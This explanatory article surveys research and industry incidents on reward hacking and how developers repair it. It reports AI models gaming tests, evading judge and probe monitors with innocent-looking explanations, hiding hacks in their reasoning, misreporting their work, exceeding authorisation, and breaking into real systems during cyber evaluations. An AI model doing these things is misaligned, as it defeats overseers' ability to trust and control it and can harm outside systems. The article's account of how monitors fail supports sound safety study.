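The most direct repair is to close the loophole. Jose and Stastny also trained models in a version of their environment without the hacks, and those models stayed about as well aligned as before. Once the loophole is closed, the policy can't get reward by cheating, so it has no cheating to conceal. But the developer has to find the loophole first, and should check whether the model has already learned harmful behavior from it.

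In February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the prompt had never mentioned one. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic returned to a version of the model from three days earlier, before it had learned these habits, then changed the training environments and resumed training.

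By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. Its automated review flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which the company tries to avoid because doing so could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them. Every repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could return to training.

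During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10 percent of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after fixing them. The figure includes broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as hackable rewards. It leaves out flawed environments that the review missed; Anthropic says that some escaped detection and that reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic has found that impossible tasks are as concerning as leaky ones. If a model can solve a task only by cheating, only dishonest attempts earn a reward. A developer auditing an environment should therefore check that an honest solution exists and passes the grader.

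### Penalising the hacks that a monitor catches

If a developer can't close every loophole, a monitor can lower the reward whenever it detects a hack during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. In the main environment, the model earned a reward of 3 for passing a programming problem's tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, but it could also pass by replacing the tests.

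The penalty has to make hacking earn less reward than honest work. Suppose a monitor is right 90 percent of the time, its errors are random, and each attempt it flags loses 3. A hack earns 3.5 minus an average penalty of 2.7, which leaves 0.8. An honest attempt that succeeds 35 percent of the time earns an average of 0.5 + 1.05, minus 0.3 for false alarms, which leaves 1.25. Both results match Wong and colleagues' figures, and the rest of the table extends the calculation.

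| Monitor's accuracy | Average reward for hacking | Honest work, 35% success | Honest work, 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 1.55 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.65 | 1.1 |

Honest work earns more reward than hacking when the monitor is more than 82.5 percent accurate on the harder problems, or 75 percent on the easier ones. This suggests that training on problems the model can often solve would be an easy improvement. When Wong and colleagues did this without a monitor, 60 percent of runs ended in hacking, compared with all runs on the harder problems.

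Real monitors did much worse than this arithmetic suggests. The researchers tried an AI judge that read the model's answers and a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. With a simple penalty from either one, most runs still ended in hacking. Simulated monitors with random errors did as well or better, even when they were only 70 percent accurate. The real monitors' errors followed patterns, and the policy learned to produce the kinds of hacks they missed.

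With the judge, hacks increasingly came with explanations that made them look innocent. In three of the runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent. The accuracy of three other judges, not used in training, fell by between 30 and 34 percent on the same runs, so a developer who brings in a new judge afterwards may be falsely reassured. With the probe, the policy first used hacks that the probe couldn't detect, and later changed its internal activity in a way that lowered the probe's score.

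Heavier and more frequent penalties suppressed more hacking, but they also made the monitor's verdict a larger part of the reward, which encouraged evasion. In the most extreme setting, 40 percent of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Wong and colleagues also tried leaving flagged attempts out of training instead of penalising them. This didn't help when the judge flagged the attempts, but when the probe flagged them, it prevented the changes in internal activity, although some hacking continued.

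The best combinations used easier problems and a more sensitive monitor. Those with a judge also used a more capable one, and those with a probe left out flagged attempts. In a medical chat environment, these combinations reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In an environment that rewarded detailed biographies, the improved judge completely suppressed invented facts, but the probe caught only about 30 percent of the hacks that emerged and helped little. These results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers knew about. Wong and colleagues conclude that monitoring can't replace designing the environment carefully.

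A KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, has drawbacks as an alternative. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a stronger KL penalty suppressed hacking in coding tasks, but mostly by preventing useful learning, and the model's accuracy stayed within 3 points of its level before training. In a few other runs with a KL penalty, Golechha and colleagues saw models learn to hack while their written reasoning still described an honest attempt. They haven't repeated this often enough to be sure of the cause.

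### Forbidding the hack in the prompt

Telling a model not to cheat is easier than repairing the training signal, but it may not prevent reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models under five prompts, ranging from asking for hacks to forbidding them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking, but every model still learned to hack. Under the prohibitions, the models' written reasoning often hid the hack or presented it as legitimate. One model could still identify the methods as reward hacks when asked, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

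Strict warnings against hacking may also make misalignment spread further. In Anthropic's 2025 study, prompts with such warnings led to far more misalignment than prompts that encouraged hacking.

This seems to conflict with CheatBench, where a simple reminder not to cheat greatly reduced cheating by some finished models. The results probably differ because a finished model is no longer receiving rewards. During training, a hack that succeeds despite a prohibition earns a high score, so the model is rewarded for disobeying an instruction as well as for fooling the test. A prohibition is therefore more useful once the model is in use than in a training environment where the hack still earns a high score.

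### Permitting the hack during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer states in the training prompt that the hack is acceptable in this setting, then leaves the statement out when people use the model. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, one such prompt told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that hacking counted as aligned behaviour. The method aims to prevent the worse behaviour that hacking can lead to, rather than the hacking itself, so the model may continue to hack during training.

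The usual explanation is that permitting a hack changes what using it implies about the model. Golechha and colleagues broadly describe emergent misalignment as a shift from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". If the prompt allows the hack, a model can use it and still be a helpful assistant.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose an observer thinks a model has a 5 percent chance of being malicious. A malicious model hacks 90 percent of the time whatever the prompt says, while a helpful one hacks 90 percent of the time when the prompt allows it and 1 percent when the prompt forbids it. If the observer sees a hack that the prompt forbade, the probability that the model is malicious rises to 83 percent. If the prompt allowed the hack, the probability stays at 5 percent. Training doesn't literally perform this calculation, but it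 may strengthen whichever character best explains the rewarded behaviour.

Jose and Stastny's results support inoculation prompting. Their inoculated models learned to hack but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never hacked. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit, but they trained only one small model, with one run for each prompt. According to The Decoder, Anthropic uses inoculation prompts in training Claude, as a safeguard in case hacks go undetected.

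Giving a model permission to hack does little to fix the original task. Golechha and colleagues found that the models they encouraged to hack learned to do so soonest, and the reward those models earned by hacking was not for good programming. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, models trained with inoculation prompts still hacked in 23 to 45 percent of coding tasks, depending on the prompt used in testing. Models trained without any countermeasure hacked in about 50 percent when tested with the training prompt.

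A more serious objection is that the misalignment may remain and reappear under certain prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on examples that can lead it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the model gave Hitler as its name 31 percent of the time. To inoculate it, they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training examples. Most of the resulting models then almost never gave that name in tests without a system prompt, but they gave it nearly every time when the same instruction was included in the test. The persona also returned in many tests with an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters.

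These experiments used fixed examples, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. To approximate this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own answers. With the exact inoculation prompt, 11.6 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were still misaligned, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers. Similar or opposite prompts no longer had any effect. A developer who uses the method should still test the finished model with prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt, since a user might well tell a coding agent that only passing the tests matters.

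Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model so that it would be safe even if somebody else later trained it in a hackable environment. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model then described hacking favourably and defended this view in debates. But after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without this training. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between hacking and misbehaviour. A model's stated views on hacking are therefore poor evidence that a repair has worked.

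### Hacks that pass between agents

Repairing one model may not be enough if it has shared its work with others. Hu and colleagues took code from two models that had learned to hack and gave it to other agents as examples. The examples came from different tasks, had passed a faulty grader, and included no instruction to cheat. The table gives the share of each agent's submissions that contained a confirmed hack after the agent saw ten examples.

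| Agent that saw the examples | Hack that resembled ordinary test code | Hack that looked out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Hacks also spread through shared memory and through plans written in ordinary language. Examples caused almost no hacking when the source model had skipped either the reinforcement learning or the earlier training on documents about the test environment, so ordinary examples from the same kinds of model did not cause the spread.

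Hu and colleagues also built chains in which each agent learned from the one before, and only the first saw the original source. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. On hard tasks, however, the hacks sometimes persisted or became more common, and in one chain the comments justifying them became more persuasive.

A simplified version of their mathematical analysis shows why difficulty matters. Suppose each agent sees k earlier submissions that passed, and a small share x of these contain a hack. About kx of the agents then see one hacked example. If such an agent copies the hack with probability θ, and agents that see no hack pass honestly with probability u, the share of hacks in the next round is roughly

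x × kθ ÷ u.

With five examples and a 5 percent chance of copying, the share of hacks halves each round if agents solve half the tasks honestly. If they solve only a tenth honestly, the share multiplies by two and a half each round. The formula holds only while hacks are rare, and growth slows once they become common.

Code review reduced the number of hacks that reached the final result, whether the programming agent or a separate one did the reviewing, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. A developer who withdraws a hacking model should probably also search the code and notes it left behind, since other agents may still be learning from them.

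### Anthropic's pause and later assessment

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber-security evaluations. A mistake by an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and stopped training in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. It added a classifier to monitor for escape attempts, and says it modified the version used in training to avoid teaching evasion. By the end of August most training had resumed, although some environments still needed manual review.

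At that point, Anthropic suspected that hackable training environments were partly responsible. It later examined the incidents more closely, along with a fourth that an earlier search had missed, and identified two faults. The models were reckless about harm in pursuit of a task, and they tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. For example, Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that the real internet was a simulation despite strong evidence against this.

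The investigation found no single cause in training. Biased reasoning appeared in some training transcripts but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. Adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. The experiment with 80 hackable environments shows that hacking can produce reckless agents, but Anthropic hasn't traced these incidents to hacking.

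Its newer models do better, though not well. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it's hard to know how they would behave in a real one.

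Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. One type, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. The new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models, but the company has agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

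### Releasing, revising or withholding the model

A developer who has repaired the signal still has to decide what to do with the model trained before the repair. If the fault appeared recently, returning to an earlier version of the model may set the developer back only a few days, as it did with Mythos Preview. If the fault appeared early, or nobody knows when it appeared, the developer can train the model further, start again from the base model, or decide not to release it.

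Further training keeps everything else the model has learned, but it can hide a fault without removing it. After RLHF, the hacking model in Anthropic's 2025 study behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and honest conversation. Afterwards, it almost never gave misaligned answers in ordinary tests. When they asked for answers in a format resembling the insecure code, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, though still only 0.41 percent of the total. A developer who chooses this repair should therefore test the model in settings like the one where it learned to hack.

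In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what the user had authorised without asking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

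The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. If training rewards finished tasks and gives too little weight to permission, it will favour agents that keep going when they should ask. OpenAI hasn't said that this happened, and it planned to investigate the cause.

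Withholding a model protects customers, but it doesn't protect everyone else from agents that the developer still runs internally. One of the Claude models that broke into outside systems was an internal research model. OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions, and it temporarily halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A developer that withholds a model therefore also needs to limit what the model can reach while researchers study it.

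Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will reuse GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later versions of GPT-6 and train it with reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra later had the lowest rate of reward hacking on Gray Swan's tracker. That is encouraging, but we can't tell from the score whether OpenAI's planned repair was responsible, or whether the new model describes its own work more honestly.
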